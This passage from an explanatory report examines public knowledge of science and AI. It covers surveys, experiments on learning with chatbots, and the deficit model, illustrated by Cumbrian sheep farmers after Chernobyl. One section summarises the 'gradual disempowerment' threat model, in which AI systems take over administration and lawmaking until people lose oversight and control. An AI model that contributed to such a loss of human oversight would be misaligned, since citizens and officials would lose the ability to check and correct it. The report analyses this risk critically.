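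Huxster and colleagues warn that designers of such tests often choose questions that spread out people's scores, as in an intelligence test. The results then show who knows more than whom, but can't show whether the public as a whole knows a lot or a little.

### Has science literacy risen or fallen?

Americans' scores on the factual quiz have changed little in a generation. They answered 59% of the questions correctly in 1992, 65% in 2014 and 62% in 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts* (2020). The share of adults with civic scientific literacy rose much more, from about 10% in 1988 to 28% in 2008, but was still 28% in 2016.

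The difference arises partly because Miller counts people who reach a threshold. If many people are just below it, a small improvement can move a lot of them above it. Bauer and colleagues point out that the minimum level for literacy changed from one early American survey to the next, so it is unclear how much of the reported change was real. Miller attributes literacy mainly to university education. In 2016, 10% of adults who had taken no college science course qualified as scientifically literate, compared with 40% of those who had taken one to three courses and 62% of those who had taken more. Some people probably took science courses because they already knew and liked the subject, so the courses may not explain the whole gap.

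According to Bauer and colleagues, Europeans' knowledge of science rose between 1992 and 2001 while their interest in it fell. Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, repeated some of the old questions in autumn 2024 and published the results in *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025). The table shows them beside earlier figures that the National Academies collected.

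| Statement | US, 2014 | Japan, 2011 | EU, 2005 | EU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years (true) | 82% | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Humans developed from earlier species of animals (true) | 49% | 78% | 70% | 67% |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (false) | 55% | 28% | 46% | 53% |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves (false) | 50% | 26% | 47% | 45% |

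Europeans answered these four questions correctly about 62% of the time in both years, although the EU's membership changed in between. No country does best on every question, and some differences come from how the questions were worded. The Japanese survey asked about "antibodies" instead of antibiotics, which makes its 28% hard to interpret.

In Europe, the share of wrong answers rose by 7 to 10 percentage points between 2021 and 2024 on several questions, including those on lasers, antibiotics and the causes of climate change. But the pandemic had forced some countries to hold the 2021 survey online, where people can look up answers, and Eurobarometer advises caution in comparing the two years. Wrong answers could also have risen because fewer people said "don't know". The long-run record shows modest gains up to the 2000s and little change since, with a possible recent decline in Europe.

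### What communities can know together

Averages like these only measure how well people answer quiz questions individually. The National Academies use a broader definition of science literacy. Its three main parts are knowing basic facts and concepts, understanding scientific practices such as testing a hypothesis, and understanding science as a social process, including peer review, funding and conflicts of interest. Their committee also argues that a community can know more than its individual members by combining what each of them knows.

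Its best example is the movement of AIDS activists in the United States. Most began with little scientific training. They often started by looking into a drug trial that patients had been asked to join, then learned how the drug was supposed to work, and went on to study the drug companies and the government committees that advised on approval. This gave them both mechanism knowledge and accountability knowledge, which they used to win alternatives to trials in which some patients received a placebo. In Woburn, Massachusetts, families gathered effects knowledge themselves. They confirmed that their town had an unusually high number of leukaemia cases and linked them to industrial chemicals in the water supply.

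These cases show what is possible, but not how often it happens, because researchers are more likely to study communities that achieved something. The AIDS activists also had unusual advantages, including existing organisations, money, political connections, and members who were doctors and scientists. The National Academies describe many other groups that monitor local air or water, but note that poor communities are often the most exposed to environmental hazards and have the fewest resources to investigate them.

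People harmed by an AI system may find it even harder to combine their knowledge. The Woburn families lived in the same town and could compare notes about their children's illnesses. Households whose benefits an agency has wrongly cut may live hundreds of miles apart, and each may assume its case is a one-off.

### Reading and arithmetic

People also need to read and handle numbers to acquire any of the three kinds of understanding. The OECD tested these skills in its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy and 25% in numeracy. Adults at Level 1 in numeracy can do simple sums with whole numbers or money, but may struggle with tasks that take several steps, such as working out a proportion. Average literacy had improved over the previous decade in only two countries,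 Denmark and Finland.

In the invented benefit case, the minister gives an error rate of 6% and the opposition gives 60%. A voter can reconcile the two figures only by noticing that each side divided the same number by a different total. Perhaps a quarter of adults would find that difficult even if a newspaper printed all the numbers.

Better schooling is only one possible remedy. The National Academies describe how health researchers came to see literacy as partly a property of the health system, because patients need less reading skill when a hospital simplifies its forms. Similarly, even a highly literate claimant would have struggled with the British benefit letters that judges criticised for leaving out the date and grounds of a decision.

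### What people know about AI

The share of American adults who say they have heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults. The share had already reached 47% in 2025, and Pew changed the wording of the question slightly in 2026. The question measures awareness rather than any of the three kinds of understanding. People can also be interested in a subject without feeling they know much about it. Most Americans say they don't know a lot about science, according to NCSES's *Science and Technology*, an official review of American opinion surveys.

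When Pew Research Center asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. No answer that at least 3% of people gave involved decisions about benefits, loans or jobs. Surveys about "AI" may therefore reveal little about what people think of the systems that make such decisions.

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research tested what people knew about AI in a poll of 2,301 American adults in August 2025. In *How do people think AI works* (2026), the education researcher Punya Mishra analyses the published data and reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules for them.

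Poll respondents also chose among four descriptions of what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned, barely more than the 25% expected if people had chosen at random. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better than others, with 27% answering correctly, so using a chatbot apparently doesn't teach people how it works.

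The wording may have made the result look somewhat worse than it is. People who find a chatbot useful may be reluctant to say it is "guessing", and many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the database answer is less mistaken than it seems. Still, a tenant who believes a council's chatbot looks up the official answer may see no reason to check what it tells her about eviction.

Another question, about AI errors, came closer to testing effects knowledge. About half of respondents (51%) knew that an AI system "hallucinates" when it makes things up, while 21% thought the word meant that it creates images in its mind. But the question is partly a vocabulary test, since someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a train time knows that it makes mistakes even if she has never come across the word. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), a difference too small to mean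 much in a poll with a margin of error of 3.2 points.

Knowing the right answers to these questions about chatbots would be of limited use to someone whose benefit had been cut, because governments also use systems that work differently. A model that picks out suspicious claims does not write text by predicting words. Some automated systems in government do look up records and apply fixed rules, so people who wrongly thought chatbots work this way might have been right about Norway's automated processing of child benefit.

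In Britain, recent surveys have mostly asked about use and attitudes. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2026 study by the pollster Ipsos for the BBC, in which 58% of the public had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and 35% used one at least weekly. In the paper's own December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, 93% had used one. Participants came from an online panel and 59% had a degree, so the sample probably includes too many confident users of technology.

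Of these respondents, 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good, but the survey did not test those skills. Between 63% and 70% said they trusted chatbots at least somewhat to give accurate information on subjects such as public services, elections and legal matters. This shows that many people would be willing to ask a chatbot how to appeal against a decision, but it doesn't show whether they could tell if the answer was wrong. Few countries outside the United States seem to have tested a representative sample of adults on how AI works, so it is hard to know whether the American results are typical.

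### Do people know where governments use AI and how to appeal?

There is almost no survey evidence on whether citizens know which public bodies use AI, how often those systems make mistakes, or where to challenge a decision. Claimants need this knowledge most, but researchers have measured it less than any other kind of public knowledge about AI.

The nearest results concern opinions or everyday products. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. That could reflect close attention to what regulators do, or a general distrust of government among people who know little about regulators. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. An even larger share will probably not notice when a government office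 uses a model to rank their benefit claims, since that happens out of their sight.

Testing accountability knowledge wouldn't be difficult. An interviewer could describe a family whose benefit an automated system has cut, then ask whether the family can demand that a person review the decision, which body hears the appeal and how long they have to file it. Unlike the answer about electrons, the right answers would differ between countries and often between benefits, so the results would be hard to compare internationally. A general poll of 2,000 people would also include few who had recently lost a benefit and so need to know the deadline. Researchers would have to survey claimants separately, which a welfare agency could easily do because it has their addresses.

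## Is public understanding eroding as AI takes over more work?

Surveys show that people know little about AI today, but it is harder to detect whether public understanding has declined over time. Americans' scores on a long-running science quiz barely changed between 1992 and 2018, before chatbots became popular. Other long-running surveys test knowledge of civics, such as whether Americans can name the three branches of government, but someone who can may have no idea how a welfare agency decides whose benefit to cut. The case for erosion therefore rests on reasons to expect a decline rather than on a measured decline in what people know about government or the economy.

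Public understanding may erode for four main reasons. AI systems may become too complex and fast to follow. Fewer people may work inside offices and firms, where they can see how decisions are made. People who let AI think for them may learn less. Those who run a system may also benefit if it is hard to understand. Researchers have measured the effect on learning, mostly among students and paid volunteers. The other three reasons are inferences from how governments and firms work.

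### Complexity and speed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that the work of AI systems may become "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Financial markets might move too quickly for human traders, and AI-drafted laws might become so intricate that people need AI to deal with them. Kulveit and colleagues base this forecast on current trends and incentives, and don't measure whether people are losing track of any particular market or agency.

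Complexity mainly keeps people from understanding how a system works, but speed could also make it harder to know what effects the system has. Suppose a supplier updates the welfare agency's model every week. An auditor who samples the benefit cuts made in March and publishes an error rate in September is describing a model that the supplier has since updated about 25 times. If the law required the agency to keep every version and its decisions, auditors could at least see whether errors were becoming more common.

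### Fewer people on the inside

A caseworker who sees several families lose money after receiving back pay can tell her manager, her union or a reporter. Her neighbours may also ask her how to appeal. If a model makes the decisions and a few staff handle complaints, perhaps nobody will see enough cases to notice the pattern. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise a related safeguard, the ability of officials and soldiers to question or refuse orders.

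Expertise may disappear before the jobs that require it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that an agency that has lost its experienced staff can't easily take decisions back from an AI system, even if the system performs badly.

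Neither paper counts the officials who could still explain a decision or report a wrong one. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who use AI at work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises several of them. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Customer-support agents, however, seem to have learned from their AI assistant. These studies measured job skills, which for a caseworker would include some knowledge of how her office reaches decisions. If the result for lawyers is typical, today's experts will stay competent but fewer newcomers will become experts.

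Automation could also make whistleblowing more effective, because each whistleblower could reveal more, even though there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. A caseworker knows only her own cases, whereas an engineer with database access could copy the records of all 10,000 benefit cuts.

### Do people learn less when they rely on AI?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct solutions, and a control group had neither. During practice, students with the ordinary version got grades 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hints got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the programs away, students who had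 used the ordinary version did 17% worse than the control group. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

Adults seem to react similarly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans recruited online a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. People who lost the assistant solved 57% of these, while people who never had one solved 74%.

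Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment and screened participants before anyone had AI, the gap shrank: those later given the assistant solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for the others. People who had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain this.

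Both experiments were short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program, to look for a change across a whole population of students. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% among high school students, and there was no detectable change among ten-year-olds. The gap did not appear in supervised tests, where students can't easily use a chatbot.

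Students also seemed to remember less. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If they had previously got 60% right, this would mean a fall to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers could not see which students had used AI, but in unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless many students were getting help.

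Voters need some mathematics to make sense of error rates, but they are more likely to use a chatbot to look something up. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, less original advice, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

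Melumad and Yun tested whether Google had simply shown people more varied information by giving 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary. The difference remained, as it did when they put live web links next to the AI's answers. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who had read a summary were not motivated to explore the sources. In another experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had done their research found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

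These results concern practical advice and participants' own sense of what they had learned. Someone may write a short text because she knows little or because she doesn't want to make the effort, and paid participants advising an imaginary friend have little reason to make it.

A smaller experiment on public questions found no such difference. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to research one of four statements, such as "Bottled water should be banned", with a search engine or a chatbot. Participants listed arguments for and against the statement before and after their research. This task comes closest to testing effects knowledge, because many such arguments are about a policy's consequences. Search users added 2.6 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.8, and the two groups explained their opinions equally well. Chatbot users also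 spent longer on their research, eight minutes compared with five and a half. The study did not directly replicate Melumad and Yun's work, and it was too small to detect a modest effect. The topics were also so familiar that participants may have had little left to learn.

Contractor and Reyes even found a benefit. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technology, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The test covered facts and how the technology works, so it came closest of all these experiments to measuring mechanism knowledge. The gain lasted among students who had asked AI to explain ideas but faded among those who had it write the essay for them, though only a handful of students did this.

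These findings conflict less than they seem to. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit and rewarded good performance, so students had a reason to spend any time they saved on reading. Liu's participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and 61% of those with an assistant mainly asked it for answers. Voters are more like Liu's participants, since having one vote gives them little reason to study an audit. A claimant who could win back 300 a month has a much stronger reason to ask a chatbot how the agency calculated her income.

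Wider reviews of research on AI in education are mostly favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many studies, and reports moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. One of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. No studies had yet examined what happens to people who use language models for many years.

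It is also unclear whether chatbots keep people from reading original sources. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who start using chatbots visit a wider range of websites. However, as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Losing those clicks can hurt the press as well as readers. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% in three years, and it cut 21% of its staff. If newspapers lose the reporters who investigate public agencies, voters may learn less about those agencies however they search.

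### Who benefits from obscurity?

A minister whose AI system often makes mistakes has a reason not to publish its error rate. Officials can also use the system's complexity as an excuse, saying that nobody could explain the decision. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI appeals to governments partly because, unlike human officials, it doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction. AI companies have a financial interest in resisting some kinds of regulation.

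*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which public administrations unite to defend their automated procedures, while citizens give up or resist in isolated ways. Citizens and officials then stop discussing how to share out public money and become opponents. The scenario draws on public anger over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court halted in 2020. But secrecy was one of the things that turned people against SyRI, which is a reason to doubt that it reliably protects those who run a system.

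Powerful organisations tried to keep voters uninformed long before modern AI, as Californian insurers did in 1988, so it is unclear whether AI makes the problem worse. Researchers could test this by comparing how often agencies refuse information requests about the same kind of decision before and after automating it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use several of these mechanisms to explain how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Historically, this dependence encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights.

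In their scenario, AI systems gradually take over much of administration, policing and the drafting of laws. Services may improve and crime may fall. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. Citizens find it harder to understand or criticise what the government does. They can question a human official, but an AI system's decision may be too complex to check without another AI system. They lose mechanism knowledge first, and then accountability knowledge, because the politicians who formally answer for a decision may no longer be making it.

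The state's declining need for citizens makes this worse. A government that depends on millions of people to file tax returns has a reason to publish rules they can follow. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would weaken. Citizens who couldn't understand the government's decisions would struggle to object to them, and the government would lose less by ignoring those who objected. It might also gain power over citizens if they came to live on state payments instead of wages.

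Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that needs its citizens less because of AI to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less tax from them. The comparison has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's strongest democracies, perhaps because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. How a government behaves when it needs its citizens less may depend on the institutions it already has.

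Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. In their account, the feedback loops all make matters worse, although people often resist new technologies. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way.

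Jedlička makes a good case that the public would not stay passive, but his examples give less reason to think its resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and prevent protest. Jedlička also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

People can also resist a technology without understanding it. Jedlička notes that the political reaction to layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames. A protest movement might therefore force a welfare agency to abandon an accurate system while a bank kept using a worse one unnoticed. Democratic oversight requires people to be able to tell which systems are accurate, or to trust someone who can.

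### Feeling in control

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to the idea of handing public tasks to AI. They analysed responses from 1,198 British adults, who each read three short descriptions of how the government handles tax, welfare and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third set described the same benefits of AI but added a paragraph about one of three risks: the state becoming dependent on AI, people struggling to challenge its decisions, or nobody being able to see how it reached them.

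Reading only about the benefits of the state's use of AI increased average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's feeling of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Reading about any of the three risks increased that feeling much more, to an average of about 5.4, compared with 4.14 among people who read about human officials. The share who felt a lack of control rose from 45% with human officials to 82% when the description mentioned dependency. Among people who read about a risk, trust fell below its level with human officials, and roughly two-thirds wanted the state to use less AI.

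The experiment measured feelings, not any of the three kinds of understanding. Participants read hypothetical descriptions, so their answers don't show how people feel after years of dealing with such systems. It is also unsurprising that people feel less in control after reading that the state can no longer manage without AI.

The people who felt least in control were those who had just learned about the risks. Wuttke and colleagues expect a similar effect in real life, which they call "failure by success". Governments adopt AI because it works well, but as it spreads, the public learns about its drawbacks and trust falls. On this view public understanding grows as AI takes over more work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to shrink. Both could be right if people learned about the general risks of AI but knew less and less about particular decisions. The experiment also gives governments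 that want to use more AI a motive to keep quiet about its risks, which might slow that learning.

### Was government ever widely understood?

The main argument against erosion is that most people never understood the economy or the state well. Lippmann complained in 1925 that nobody could keep up with public affairs, and most people today couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how their pension fund values a bond. For decades, the US Internal Revenue Service has used a confidential scoring formula to help choose which tax returns to audit. People have managed without understanding these institutions by relying on regulators, courts and journalists, and by voting governments out when things went badly. An AI system that calculates benefits may be no harder for the average claimant to understand than the office it replaces.

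This argument is strong for ordinary citizens, whose mechanism knowledge can't fall far if it was always low. It is weaker for the people they rely on. In the old office, the mother in the benefit example didn't know how the agency calculated her income, but a caseworker did and could have told her that the back pay was the problem. If the agency no longer has anyone who can do this, it has lost something that earlier complex institutions had. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) similarly argues that citizens can safely delegate lawmaking to representatives as long as journalists, courts, associations and voters can still criticise and replace them. Likewise, not everyone has to understand AI, but some people must be able to interpret the systems, and those affected must be able to challenge them.

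How quickly such people disappear depends on how quickly organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, an agency may have years in which experienced caseworkers work alongside a new system and can catch its mistakes. But slow change is not necessarily safe. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual, and an agency that loses a few experts each year may not notice the loss until the last one retires.

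An audit office could check whether understanding is eroding without waiting for a national survey. Each year it could give a random sample of caseworkers ten recent decisions from their own agency and ask them to explain each one and how a claimant could challenge it. If their answers got worse as the agency automated more of its work, that would be direct evidence of erosion among the people claimants ask for help.

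## Does giving people more information make them better judges?

If people know little about AI, the obvious remedy is to tell them more. Scientists and governments have tried this with science since the 1980s, usually hoping that a better-informed public would also support science more. Researchers still disagree about whether it worked and whether support was the right goal.

### The deficit model

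In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on the public understanding of science. The report, by a committee under the geneticist Walter Bodmer, urged scientists to explain their work to the public. According to *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008), people in Europe and North America seemed to be growing more sceptical about science, and scientists feared cuts in research funding. Surveys then showed that most people knew few textbook facts, and many scientists thought this explained the scepticism.

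Critics gave the name "deficit model" to the view that people doubt science or technology because they lack knowledge, and that supplying information will remove the doubt. On this view, fewer people would fear nuclear power or microwave ovens if more of them understood the physics.

People who doubt science may well know less about it than others do, but that doesn't mean a leaflet would reassure them. They may distrust whoever wrote it. Or other people may like science for a reason a leaflet can't provide, such as a good job in a technical industry, which they got through the same long education that gave them their knowledge.

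Some early surveys didn't fit the model. Allum and colleagues report that in Britain, people who knew more science thought better of science in general but worse of research on human embryos. Other researchers found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology included both strong supporters and strong opponents. Knowledge may have helped these people form an opinion, but it didn't lead them all to the same one.

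### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known criticism of the deficit model in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, about the advice they received after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

Thunderstorms in early May had washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills. The government said there was no risk to health. But on 13 May the agriculture ministry found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the legal limit of 1,000 (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). On 20 June it banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks.

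Three weeks seemed long enough because a lamb excretes about half the caesium in its body every 12 days. After 21 days, a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels should be down to 1,500 × (½)^(21/12), or about 450. But the calculation holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. Scientists expected it to, because they had studied lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so tightly that plants can't take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the grass. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

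The farmers didn't know the chemistry of caesium either, but they knew their sheep and their land. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the radioactivity fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer told Wynne that the flock would turn it into "a desert in days". Some farmers who waited as advised lost their compensation because they had not sold their lambs within the set period.

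Scientists also tested whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium. They spread different amounts on several plots and fenced sheep in on each. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Many farmers doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl at all. In 1957 a reactor at the Sellafield nuclear complex, on the nearby coast, had caught fire and spread caesium over much the same hills. Government scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart by the caesium's rough age. Nuclear fuel contains two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other, so the ratio of the slower-decaying form to the faster one rises over time. It was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl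 and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The scientists presented this test as conclusive, but they later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

When Wynne asked farmers why they didn't believe the test, many of them talked about the secrecy after the fire. He first thought they had missed the question, then realised this was their answer. They couldn't check the ratio, but they knew the record of the people reporting it. The same experts had recently said, just as confidently, that the fallout would have no effect and that the ban would last three weeks. Farmers had also watched the measurements being taken. One saw 13 or 14 of his sheep fail a radiation test, then only three fail when the inspector retested them.

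Wynne concluded that people don't judge information separately from the institutions that supply it. They consider how those institutions have treated them and whether the experts respect their knowledge. A farmer who ignores official advice may have understood it. Clearer leaflets would not have helped much, but it might have helped if scientists had admitted their mistakes and uncertainty.

Wynne interviewed the farmers but did not test their knowledge. They clearly had effects knowledge, because they could say what each restriction would do to a hill farm. They also had some accountability knowledge, because they remembered who had promised what. They had little mechanism knowledge about caesium, and some of their theories were doubtful. Some thought the government had known all along that the contamination would last, while others thought its scientists were too arrogant to notice their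 own ignorance. The farmers had good reason to doubt the scientists because of their bad record, but they couldn't learn what was true from that record alone.

Listening to the farmers would not have prevented the mistake about the soil. The ministry needed ecologists for that, and some ecologists told Wynne that they had warned the government and been ignored.

Relations improved later, at least locally. Nisbet, a radiation scientist who studied alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, describes how farmers helped teams measure their sheep and discussed what the numbers meant. The farmers came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who spoke plainly and were open about what they didn't know. Nisbet worked with farmers herself, which may colour her account, but she also reports that the farmers never lost their deep mistrust of central government.

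### Who counts as an expert?

Many scholars took Wynne's study as proof that lay people have expertise of their own. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, think this is a misreading. They see the farmers as a small group of specialists without certificates, rather than as lay people, and the dispute as one between two sets of experts.

Collins and Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to contribute to a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold a useful conversation with its specialists. The farmers could contribute to the study of hill sheep but couldn't talk to radiation scientists in the scientists' terms. Two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them can talk to the other in its terms. The scientists could have learned to talk to the farmers, or someone such as a Greenpeace scientist could have translated.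 The same reasoning limits the authority of scientists, because a physicist is just another member of the public outside her own speciality.

Collins and Evans separate expertise from the right to a say by imagining that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' right to be consulted, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge of sheep. In the benefit example, the agency should hear the mother because it cut her money, even if she knows nothing about its system. It should also hear a welfare adviser for what she has learned from hundreds of cases, even if she has never claimed a benefit.

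Collins and Evans also argue that the public should sometimes have less influence on technical questions. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras, and the flask survived. Collins and Evans think the viewers lacked the expertise to help judge the flask's safety. A minister who showed reporters an AI system deciding one benefit claim correctly would offer the same kind of evidence.

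But people without technical expertise can judge experts. They can ask whether experts have been wrong before, contradict themselves or stand to gain from what they say. Collins and Evans call this ability "discrimination" and think the farmers had an unusual amount of it because they lived beside Sellafield. Voters would need a similar ability to judge a minister who vouches for an AI system.

In practice, somebody has to decide who the experts are while the dispute is still going on. In Cumbria that would have been the agriculture ministry, which had already failed to recognise the farmers' expertise. Collins and Evans accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and don't offer a clean solution.

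### Do people who know more like science more?

Wynne studied one community in depth. Allum and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 193 national surveys from 40 countries, carried out between 1989 and 2004. For each survey they estimated the equation

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error,

in which b₁ shows how much more favourable people with more knowledge are than others of the same gender, age and education. They expressed b₁ in standard deviations, so that they could compare surveys with different scales. This gave them 499 estimates, because many surveys asked about several technologies. They then combined these in a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that estimates from the same survey or country may resemble each other.

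The pooled value of b₁ was 0.08. If people's attitudes typically differ from the average by 10 points on some scale, someone whose knowledge is one standard deviation above average would be only 0.8 points more favourable than an otherwise similar person with average knowledge. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary studies that found no association, the pooled value fell to 0.05, which was still more than chance would explain.

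The link depended on which technology and which kind of knowledge the surveys covered. The table adds up the model's coefficients for each combination.

| Attitude towards | General science knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no surveys |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
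| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for genetic medicine are imprecise, and the link between general scientific knowledge and attitudes was not reliably different for genetic medicine or nuclear power than for science in general. The clearest exceptions are genetically modified food and environmental science, where general knowledge made almost no difference to attitudes. Knowledge of genes predicted people's views on modified food better than knowledge of electrons and lasers did. If AI is similar, scores on a general computing quiz would be a poor guide to what people think of an AI system in a welfare office.

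However, a favourable answer is not always a sign of good judgement. The surveys that Allum and colleagues used included the statement that science would fix environmental damage without people having to live very differently. Someone might disagree with it because she knows a great deal about the subject.

In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues used a 2018 survey of 149,000 people to extend the search to 144 countries. People who scored higher on science literacy had more positive attitudes to science in every country except Morocco. With controls for factors such as income and schooling, the standardised coefficient was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14.

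Survey results are rarely so consistent across the world, but the literacy measure was weak. It consisted of three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, how well people understood a definition of science the interviewer had just read out, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. These hardly test any of the three kinds of understanding. The quizzes Allum and colleagues used, such as versions of the Oxford scale, come closer to testing mechanism knowledge.

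Neither study can show that knowledge makes people like science. Sturgis and colleagues point out that people who already like science may be more inclined to learn about it. They also note a long-standing worry that the deficit model blames the public for controversies and so lets policymakers dismiss criticism that may be justified.

### When knowledge drives people apart

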